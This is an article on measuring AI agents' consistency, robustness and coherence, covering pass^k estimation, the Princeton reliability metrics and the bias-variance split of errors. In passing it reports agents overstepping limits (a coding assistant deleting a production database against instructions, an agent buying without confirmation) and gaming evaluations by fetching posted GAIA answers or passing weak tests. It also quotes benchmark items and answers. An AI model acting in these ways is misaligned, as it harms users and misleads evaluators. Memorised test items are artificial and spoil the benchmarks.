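# Measuring the stability, coordination and long-run coherence of AI agents

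## What agent benchmarks score, and what the alternatives would score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools. It looks up an order, edits a file or searches the web, reads the result and chooses its next step. Companies define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's definition is based on doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's is based on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. Most benchmarks report a success rate, the share of single attempts in which the agent completes the task. A growing number of proposals would also score the agent's behaviour, such as whether it behaves consistently across repeated attempts, sticks to its goal and obeys rules.

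A task from *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), illustrates the parts of an agent system. A customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If Mei can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. A second language model plays Mei from a written instruction. The agent has the shop's policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. The scaffold is the software that gives the agent's model these tools, keeps the conversation in memory and calls the model again after every step. A run is one complete attempt, from Mei's first message to the end of the conversation. The trajectory is the ordered record of that run: the agent looks up the order, compares prices, tells Mei that she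 can save $54.04 or $41.64, waits for her yes, and files the return.

### How four benchmarks keep score

Yao and colleagues grade each run after the conversation ends. A program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state, which they wrote down beforehand, and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Nothing else in the trajectory affects the grade, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that breaks the shop's policy by filing the return without asking Mei to confirm can still score 1.

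Software benchmarks usually grade an agent's work by running tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with the change the developers accepted. The agent gets the report or request and the code, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one test failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that nothing else has broken. A task counts as resolved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

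A test can be too weak to show that a patch fixes the reported problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in how seaborn, a Python plotting package, handled missing values in two inputs. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so a patch could pass and leave the other cases broken. The paper also cites an earlier finding that agents can pass without fixing the reported problem on 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset filtered for clear and checkable tasks, and on 7.7% in the smaller Lite subset.

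*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions, each with one short answer. One question asks for the enrolment of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website; the answer is 90. Finding it takes browsing and several steps, but the grader checks only whether the agent's answer is a near-exact match for the correct string, and does not score how the agent found it.

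GAIA results also show how much a score can depend on the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 58.2% on a low reasoning setting in one scaffold, and at 55.8% on a high setting in another, where the run cost two and a half times as much. The gap is only about four questions out of 165, too small to rank the scaffolds, but the extra reasoning did not produce a better score. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same scaffold and under the same conditions, the difference is evidence about the models. If each model runs in a scaffold tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

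METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, converts success rates into a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from one-second choices to jobs of many hours. They timed skilled people on most of them and estimated the rest. Then they ran each agent about eight times per task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

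$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a successful human takes, $\beta$ sets how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the organisation's current estimates, also gives an 80% horizon. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

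### What an average hides

Over many runs, two agents can both average a 60% success rate on the same ten tasks but differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run.

Anyone working with the two agents would notice the difference within a week. The steady agent's owner can find out which four tasks it fails and give those to a person. The erratic agent's owner can't do this, because a task that went well on Monday may fail on Tuesday. If Mei's refund were one of the tasks, the erratic agent would have less than a 2% chance of handling it correctly eight times in a row.

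But the erratic agent does better where a trustworthy check exists, as with code and a good set of tests. Its owner can let it try again until an attempt passes, and five attempts would solve about 99% of tasks, while the steady agent would still solve only six in ten. In customer service there is usually no second attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all k runs at the same task succeed. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of their retail tasks in single runs, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. A perfectly steady agent would have stayed at 61% and a perfectly erratic one would have dropped to about 2%, so GPT-4o fell between the two. Some of its variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed from run to run.

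METR's horizon has the same limitation, because a 50% success rate on hour-long tasks could come from an agent that always solves the same half of them or from one that solves each of them half the time. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for models, which suggests that part of the 50% comes from a split between easy and hard tasks. An 80% horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will succeed four times in five on any particular task.

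Averages also ignore how serious each failure is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file each as one failed run.

### What the alternative proposals want scored

The proposals use overlapping vocabularies, but the properties they want to measure fall roughly under six heads.

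| Property | What a score would capture | In Mei's case |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The same task, repeated or reworded, has the same outcome, at similar cost | Mei gets the same refund however she phrases the request |
| Long-run coherence | The agent keeps to its goal and to earlier facts over many steps | Fifty messages later, the agent still picks the option that saves her more |
| Foresight | The agent anticipates its own failures and the effects of its actions | It warns her that filing the return rules out the exchange |
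| Compliance | The agent obeys stated rules, whether or not the task succeeds | It asks her to confirm before it files anything |
| Coordination | Several agents divide work without getting in each other's way | A refund agent and a stock agent do not make conflicting changes to her order |
| Fairness | Agents share benefits and burdens acceptably and treat their counterparts alike | The shop's agent offers the same terms to any customer's agent, whoever built it |

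The most developed proposal, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, borrows from safety engineering. In aviation, nuclear power and cars, certifying a system means assessing how much its behaviour varies, how it degrades under stress and how bad its worst failures are. American aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The Princeton group turns these concerns into twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The group was responding to incidents with agents that had previously looked capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The group leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide a disaster that happens once in a hundred runs. Princeton's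 *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for 15 agents.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software firm SAP, compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. It found that task completion remains the main measure, while businesses also need consistent behaviour that auditors can check and agents that follow rules about who may see which data. IBM's *What is AI agent evaluation?* lists a "policy adherence rate", the percentage of responses that comply with an organisation's policies, and a fairness score that measures disparities between groups of users. A high score for fairness to users would be poor evidence of fairness among agents, and vice versa.

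The idea of scoring fairness among agents comes from research on cooperation. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against judging agents by how they play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which two players each gain by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Such games are simple, and models have probably seen them in training. Describing the same game differently can change how a model plays it, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An agent too inept to pursue its own interest may look cooperative, which would falsely reassure people. Tilli would instead measure properties such as impartiality, trustworthiness and compliance with norms one at a time, and establish separately how each affects interactions between agents. Simulated games would then be used to check the predictions.

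Coherence over long runs has a less established place in the literature. Lassiter and Bent list "temporal coherence", meaning logical consistency across memory, context and intent, as one of five dimensions of agency. The more informal sources are forum posts and practitioners' essays. Allen (2025), in *Why Judgment, Not Accuracy, Will Decide the Future of Agentic AI*, wants to judge agents on whether they follow their own plans consistently while adapting to surprises, but concedes that nobody can fully script such a test in advance.

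### What validating a measure means

Any of these scores could be precise and still useless. Three checks matter.

A measurement is repeatable if measuring the same thing again gives about the same number. Unsteady agents need more runs to achieve this. In one pass through ten tasks, the erratic agent would score between 40% and 80% about nine times in ten; over a hundred runs per task, its average would be close to 60%. GAIA results also vary because the tasks use the live web, which is why *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses GAIA as a test case for estimating uncertainty. METR's horizons are less precise than their decimal places make them look. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the best models of the time. Adding long tasks is part of the remedy, and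 METR's January 2026 update enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. The weak seaborn test lacks it, because a patch that doesn't fix the bug passes. Using the time humans take on a task as a stand-in for its difficulty raises a subtler problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

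Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour on new tasks or in real use. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's own internal coding jobs, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so the forecast depended on whose times were used. Domain matters at least as much. METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work.

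### Why behavioural scores often need a judge

A program can compare two databases, count steps, add up costs and check an agent's stated confidence against its results. It is much worse at deciding whether Mei really agreed to the return, or whether the agent's warning was clear. Those judgements require reading the trajectory, and people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of trajectories. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's behaviour. To score compliance, Rabanser and colleagues give a judge a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data, and have it look for violations in each task.

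The judge then becomes part of the measuring instrument, and it has its own faults. Mialon and colleagues warned in 2023 that model-based grading relies on a judge stronger than the model under test, so the newest models have no suitable judge. They also cited judges' bias towards the first option they see, and errors subtle enough to go unnoticed. GAIA used short answers partly to avoid these problems, but people grading conduct can't do the same. For them, Zhu and colleagues list the validity of the evaluator as a requirement, separate from whether the tasks test the right thing. A judge that overlooks half the violations would consistently make every agent look more obedient than it is.

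## Consistency across repeated and reworded tasks

Consistency depends less on a judge than any other behavioural property does, because a program can rerun a task and compare the results, actions and cost. However, repeated runs cost money, so evaluators make few of them, and rewording a task can change its meaning.

### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k one task at a time and then average across tasks. If one run at a given task succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent runs all succeed with probability $p^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to work from $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of those runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes, so the estimate for the task is

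$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Every group of $k$ runs has a $p^k$ chance of containing only successes, so the estimate is right on average. The simpler formula, $(c/n)^k$, is too high on average, because an overestimate of $p$ raises the result more than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

For a single task, though, the estimate can be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The estimator gives 17% only as an average over many sets of ten runs. A single set gives 0 for seven successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for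 nine and 100% for ten. Evaluators therefore need many tasks, or many more runs than k, to get a reliable estimate.

Average pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, also depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench's retail tasks was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only $0.61^8$, or about 2%, so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks.

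*ReliabilityBench* (2026) states that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k when runs are independent, and attributes departures from this rule to coupling between runs. The rule is correct for one task, but over a whole benchmark pass^k differs from the average single-run rate to the power k even if every run is independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that faces a task with a 20% success rate three-quarters of the time and a task with an 80% success rate the rest of the time. Its average success rate is 35%, and $0.35^8$ is about 0.02%, but its actual pass^8 is about 4%, nearly all of it from the easier task.

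Milletarì and Kundu also separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs at each, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\tau^2+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/N}{M}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of success probabilities between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. Take the steady and the erratic agent from earlier, both at 60%, and suppose their ten tasks are a random sample of the work they will do. After one run per task, both averages have a standard error of about 15 points as estimates for that wider work, and nothing in the two scores tells the agents apart. After a hundred runs per task, the erratic agent's standard error is about 1.5 points and the steady agent's is still about 15, since the only way to learn more about the steady agent is to give it new tasks.

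Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report current pass^k figures for 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for IT access. They ran each model 20 times on every task, resetting the database before each attempt so that runs could not affect one another. A program then checked the final records, including any that the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single runs, and on all 20 runs for 47.53% of tasks (its pass^20). Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded on 57.37% of single runs but had a pass^20 of 17.60%, so the gap between the two models widened from about 9 points to about 30. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries but had a pass^20 of only 10.93%.

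These pass^20 values are probably somewhat high. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks with no failures, but no whole number of tasks out of 507 gives 17.60%. Li and colleagues appear to have used the shortcut $(c/n)^k$, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 a score of 36%, while the unbiased formula gives it zero.

Coding agents show a similar gap over fewer runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, was two to three times pass^3. Evaluators need both numbers, because an agent can have a low pass^k whether it always fails or sometimes succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks in several stages, has tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero and the best reached 11.1%, but these scores don't show how often agents solved a task in only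 one or two of the three runs. On the "stop" tier, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right either all three times or never.

### The Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score that captures consistent failure as well as consistent success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remains even then, for instance from rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. They acknowledge that agents running at a higher temperature may be less reliable than these results suggest.

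They then repeated the tasks with three kinds of change. First, GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Second, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. Third, they changed the format of the tools and their data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. They also scored the agents' confidence and rule-breaking.

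Outcome consistency starts from $\hat p$, the share of an agent's $K$ runs at one task that succeeded. The score for that task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

and the agent's overall score is the average over all its tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $(2p-1)^2$. The steady agent has a $p$ of 1 or 0 on every task and scores 1. The erratic agent has a $p$ of 0.6 everywhere and should score $0.2^2$, or 0.04. Princeton University credits four readers with catching a mistake in an earlier formula, which gave every task with mixed results a zero, whether the agent had succeeded in four runs out of five or in three.

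Five runs are too few to show how erratic an erratic agent is. Chance alone makes some sets of five look more uniform than the agent really is, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2\hat p-1)^2\big]=(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

An agent that in effect flips a coin on every task should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2. The erratic 60% agent averages about 0.23 instead of 0.04. Replacing a score $C$ with $(KC-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs, removes this inflation. For five runs, the correction turns 0.2 into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. The Princeton group chose its formula to describe the runs it had observed, which is legitimate, but anyone who treats the score as a property of the agent needs the correction.

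An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. This is intended, since a user can avoid giving it those tasks. But you can't tell from the score why the agent fails so regularly. While auditing its GAIA scaffold, the group found that a missing software import had made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The formula counts those failures as perfect consistency, though the scaffold caused them. The group also found agents going straight to online copies of GAIA's answers, and an agent that does this reliably will look consistent too. The group has since fixed the import and blocked the common sites that host the answers.

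Two further scores compare the agent's actions. Princeton University's *Methodology* specifies that only successful runs count, since failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons. The first score looks at which types of action the agent used and how often. If $P$ and $Q$ are the action frequencies in two runs and $M$ is their average, then

$$d_{\text{JS}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}\,,\qquad C^{d}_{\text{traj}}=1-\overline{d_{\text{JS}}}$$

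$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the bar means an average over pairs of runs. This Jensen–Shannon distance is zero when two runs take actions in the same proportions, regardless of order. Omitting the square root, as the paper's table does, would raise the score for a divergence of 0.04 from 0.80 to 0.96.

The second score measures how similar the order of actions is between runs. It is calculated by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's list of actions into another's (the Levenshtein distance), dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the average over pairs of runs from 1. Suppose one run of Mei's task opens her order, looks up prices, asks her to confirm and files the return, and a second run looks up prices before it opens the order. The mix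 of actions is identical, so the first score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two edits, and each list has four actions, so the second score is 0.5. A third run that files the return before asking Mei to confirm breaks a rule, but it is also two edits from the first run, so it scores the same as the harmless swap.

Resource consistency compares what the runs consume:

$$C_{\text{res}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\Big)$$

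The set $R$ includes money, time, and the numbers of model calls, actions and errors, and $\sigma_r/\mu_r$ is each resource's standard deviation across runs divided by its mean. If this ratio is 20% for every resource, the score is 0.82. The paper's appendix describes the score as covering only successful runs, while the methodology page includes all runs. The choice affects the score of an agent that uses up its budget when it gets stuck.

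For robustness, the group divides accuracy under each kind of change by ordinary accuracy, and caps the result at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

The cap removes only lucky results, so an agent unaffected by the change will still tend to score slightly below 1. The ratio also compares averages, so if a paraphrase makes an agent fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, the score is a perfect 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly objects that pass^k, as an aggregate, doesn't show which tasks got better or worse. It proposes running each task repeatedly under both conditions and applying paired statistical tests, which compare the two conditions task by task.

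### What 15 agents scored

Princeton University's online leaderboard gives each agent one set of scores for both benchmarks combined. The table shows the range of these scores across the 15 agents.

| Score | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
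| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed tool formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models, which is fair for those in the middle of the table but a little harsh for those at the top. With five runs, a task that an agent passes on some runs and fails on others can score only 0.36 or 0.04, so an overall score of 0.70 means that the agent had mixed results on between 31% and 47% of tasks. The four most accurate agents, which complete 75% to 80% of tasks, score 0.81 to 0.87, which means mixed results on roughly 14% to 30%. Part of their lead follows from their higher accuracy, because an agent that averages 80% can't score below 0.36, while one that averages 50% can fall to zero. Still, varying results on even one request in seven would be a problem for an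 airline, particularly as these are identical requests at the lowest temperature available.

All 15 agents score 9 to 19 points higher for consistency in the mix of their actions than in the order. They use the same tools each time but in a different sequence. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to unstable planning. Some of the gap must also come from steps that can be done in any sequence, like Mei's prices and her order, and the scores can't separate this from unstable planning.

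The group also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure may also be part of the explanation. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard completes 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, presumably because it fails so many tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for GAIA's hardest questions, on which some models become more consistent. The action scores exclude failures, but a weak agent probably succeeds on easy tasks, which take few steps and leave little room to vary. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.87 for consistency in its mix of actions, which is among the better scores.

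In the robustness tests, the agents coped well with faults and changed formats but less well with paraphrase. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a server failure is a real obstacle and a paraphrase shouldn't be one. But the fault test was mild, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that an agent can handle a real outage. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures. About two-thirds of 20-call runs would therefore contain no lasting fault.

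The paraphrase test has the opposite weakness, because a paraphrase can change the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase first suggests that the tower is in France and then asks about Paris, which does two of the agent's steps for it. Other paraphrases could lose a detail and make the task harder. Either way, the score would depend on the paraphrase as well as the agent. Paraphrasing hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because an airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions, so it often takes the same one even if it slightly misreads the request. In GAIA, the agent searches the open web, where a slight misreading can lead to a different search.

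The agent most robust to paraphrase (0.96) also has the lowest outcome consistency (0.55). It completes about half its tasks however the user words them, but which tasks it completes often changes between runs, so customers would get different results from day to day.

### Separating rewording from ordinary variation

An agent may behave differently on a reworded task because of the new wording, or because its behavior varies even when the wording stays the same. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistics that can distinguish these two causes.

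For outputs they start with a kernel, here a function $k$ that rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1. An evaluator can choose exact match, closeness in meaning or a judge's verdict. From one original prompt and $n$ variants come $n+1$ outputs, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$U_n=\binom{n+1}{2}^{-1}\sum_{0\le i<j\le n}k(y_i,y_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic. It is an unbiased estimate of how similar two outputs will be, so it needs no correction for inflation when there are few runs. In their experiments, Raj and colleagues compare only whether each run passed or failed. Two runs with the same success probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so an agent that passes half the time scores 0.5 on this scale, and a score of 0.75 corresponds to about 0.5 on Princeton's.

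They also test whether each score differs significantly from perfect consistency, but the test adds little. A perfectly consistent agent never produces two outputs that disagree, so a single disagreement rules out perfect consistency without any statistics. Nearly all their results are significant, which shows only that the agents are not perfectly consistent.

The treatment of trajectories is more useful. Raj and colleagues run the original task several times and the changed task several times, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy:

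$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k}(\text{original, original})+\overline{k}(\text{changed, changed})-2\,\overline{k}(\text{original, changed})$$

Each term is an average similarity between trajectories. An erratic agent's runs of the original task differ from each other about as much as they differ from its runs of the changed task, so the terms cancel and the discrepancy is near zero. The discrepancy rises only if the change itself shifts the agent's behaviour. The Princeton ratios apply a similar correction to accuracy but not to actions.

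The method needs positive definite kernels so that the discrepancy behaves like a squared distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance yields one for the mix of actions. The Levenshtein distance isn't known to yield one for their order, so Raj and colleagues use a global alignment kernel instead, which sums over all the ways of aligning two sequences, giving poorer alignments less weight, rather than using only the best one. Their significance test also assumes that every task in a benchmark produces the same distribution of trajectories, which is implausible when the tasks are 500 different software bugs.

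Researchers tested two agents, GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, on software bugs, data transformation and function calling, with three trials per prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt, translating it into another language and back, or adding irrelevant text moderately hurt performance, and pass-or-fail agreement stayed between 0.75 and 0.90. Changing the task's surroundings hurt it more. In one variant, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a fake issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to about 25%, with a wide margin of error, and its agreement fell to 0.605. Its mix of actions stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.931, but the similarity of their order was only 0.549. The Princeton study found the same pattern, the same tools used in a different sequence, with other agents and tasks.

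Another variant asked for function calls in XML, a text format with paired tags, instead of the more common JSON. Kimi-K2's accuracy dropped to 0.1% and its agreement to 0.345. Random variation can't explain agreement below one half, so the change must have turned successes into failures. Raj and colleagues found mismatched tags and missing brackets in the outputs. It's debatable whether this counts as inconsistency, because a model that can't write valid XML lacks a skill, and an ordinary success rate on XML tasks would show that.

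Raj and colleagues also weight edits by where in the run they occur, since an agent may reasonably explore at the start but should have settled by the end. On data tasks with shuffled column headers, giving late edits more weight raised Codex's order score from 0.646 to 0.711 and lowered OpenHands's from 0.431 to 0.377. Codex's runs differed mostly in their early steps, while OpenHands's runs were still diverging much later. A developer could use this difference to decide whether to make an agent's planning more consistent or add a check before it finishes.

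All these trajectory scores depend on how finely the evaluator labels actions. If the log records only "ran a shell command", listing a folder and deleting it count as the same action. Raj and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to sort runs into distinct strategies, and concluded that the metrics need to account for the content of each command. Finer labels would make every agent look less consistent, so scores from two evaluators are comparable only if both label actions the same way.

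### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ten ideas every time would get a perfect consistency score but be useless. An agent that knows several routes to a solution may get around an obstacle that stops one with a fixed routine. During training, a model has to try unfamiliar approaches to discover better ones. An erratic agent also has an advantage when good tests allow retries.

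Rabanser and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that their scores describe behaviour without prescribing it. Users should therefore weight the scores to suit the job, drop those that conflict with it, or treat them only as diagnostics. A company running a coding agent in an automated pipeline needs identical requests to produce identical results, while the owner of a brainstorming tool can raise the temperature and ignore the consistency score.

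The reply works well for outcome consistency, because hardly anyone wants a refund to depend on chance. It works less well for the action scores, which make up a third of the group's combined consistency score unless the user removes them. Some variations in an agent's actions matter and others don't, and this differs from step to step within a single task. At Mei's shop, the agent can open her order before or after it checks prices, but it should always ask before it files the return.

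## Coherence as the pattern of an agent's errors

An agent that fails a task on ten runs may have repeated one mistake or made ten different ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure which of these happens, because they think it bears on how advanced AI would go wrong. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal would err in the same direction every time, whereas the failures of a "hot mess" would serve no goal and look more like industrial accidents.

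### Splitting error into bias and variance

The measure starts from a standard statistical identity:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Squared bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, so it captures the mistake that the model keeps repeating. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and ask it the same question again and again. Error-incoherence is the share of the error, over a whole set of questions, that comes from variance:

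$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

At 0, every error is a repeat of the same mistake. At 1, the average answer is right and all the error is scatter.

Because the score is a share, it doesn't measure how much error there is. Suppose model A has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.25. Model B has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, so its total error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 0.80. B has less bias and less variance than A, yet it scores as less coherent. Hägele and colleagues intend this, since they want to know what errors look like regardless of how common they are, but it makes the score unsuitable for choosing the more dependable model.

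For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Let $y$ put all its probability on the correct answer, and let $f$ be the probabilities the model gives in one sample. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(\text{correct})\big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},\qquad \bar f(c)\propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f(c)]\big)$$

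$D_{\text{KL}}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\bar f$ is a geometric mean of the samples. If the model answers with a single letter, the researchers give the other options a probability of about $10^{-12}$ instead of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

On SWE-bench, each run produces a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every unit test the agent's patch passes. A perfect patch produces all ones. For a test that the agent passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. They add up to $1-p$, so the error-incoherence for that test is $p$. An agent that passes a test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, and one that passes it once in ten has 0.1.

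Over many tests, the score is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failed test would pass if the agent tried again. If each task had only one test, the steady agent from earlier would score 0 and the erratic agent 0.6.

Scoring tests instead of tasks can mislead, though. A typical SWE-bench task has one test for the bug and 51 for everything else. Suppose an agent never fixes the bug, and on one run in 30 its patch also breaks the other 51 tests. The agent fails the task every time, almost always in the same way, but its error-incoherence is about 0.61 because that one run produces most of its failed tests.

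### What the experiments found

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, a general-knowledge test; SWE-bench Verified; and questions about a model's attitudes to safety-related matters, such as being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt included example questions, and the team took three samples with each of ten different sets of examples, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt.

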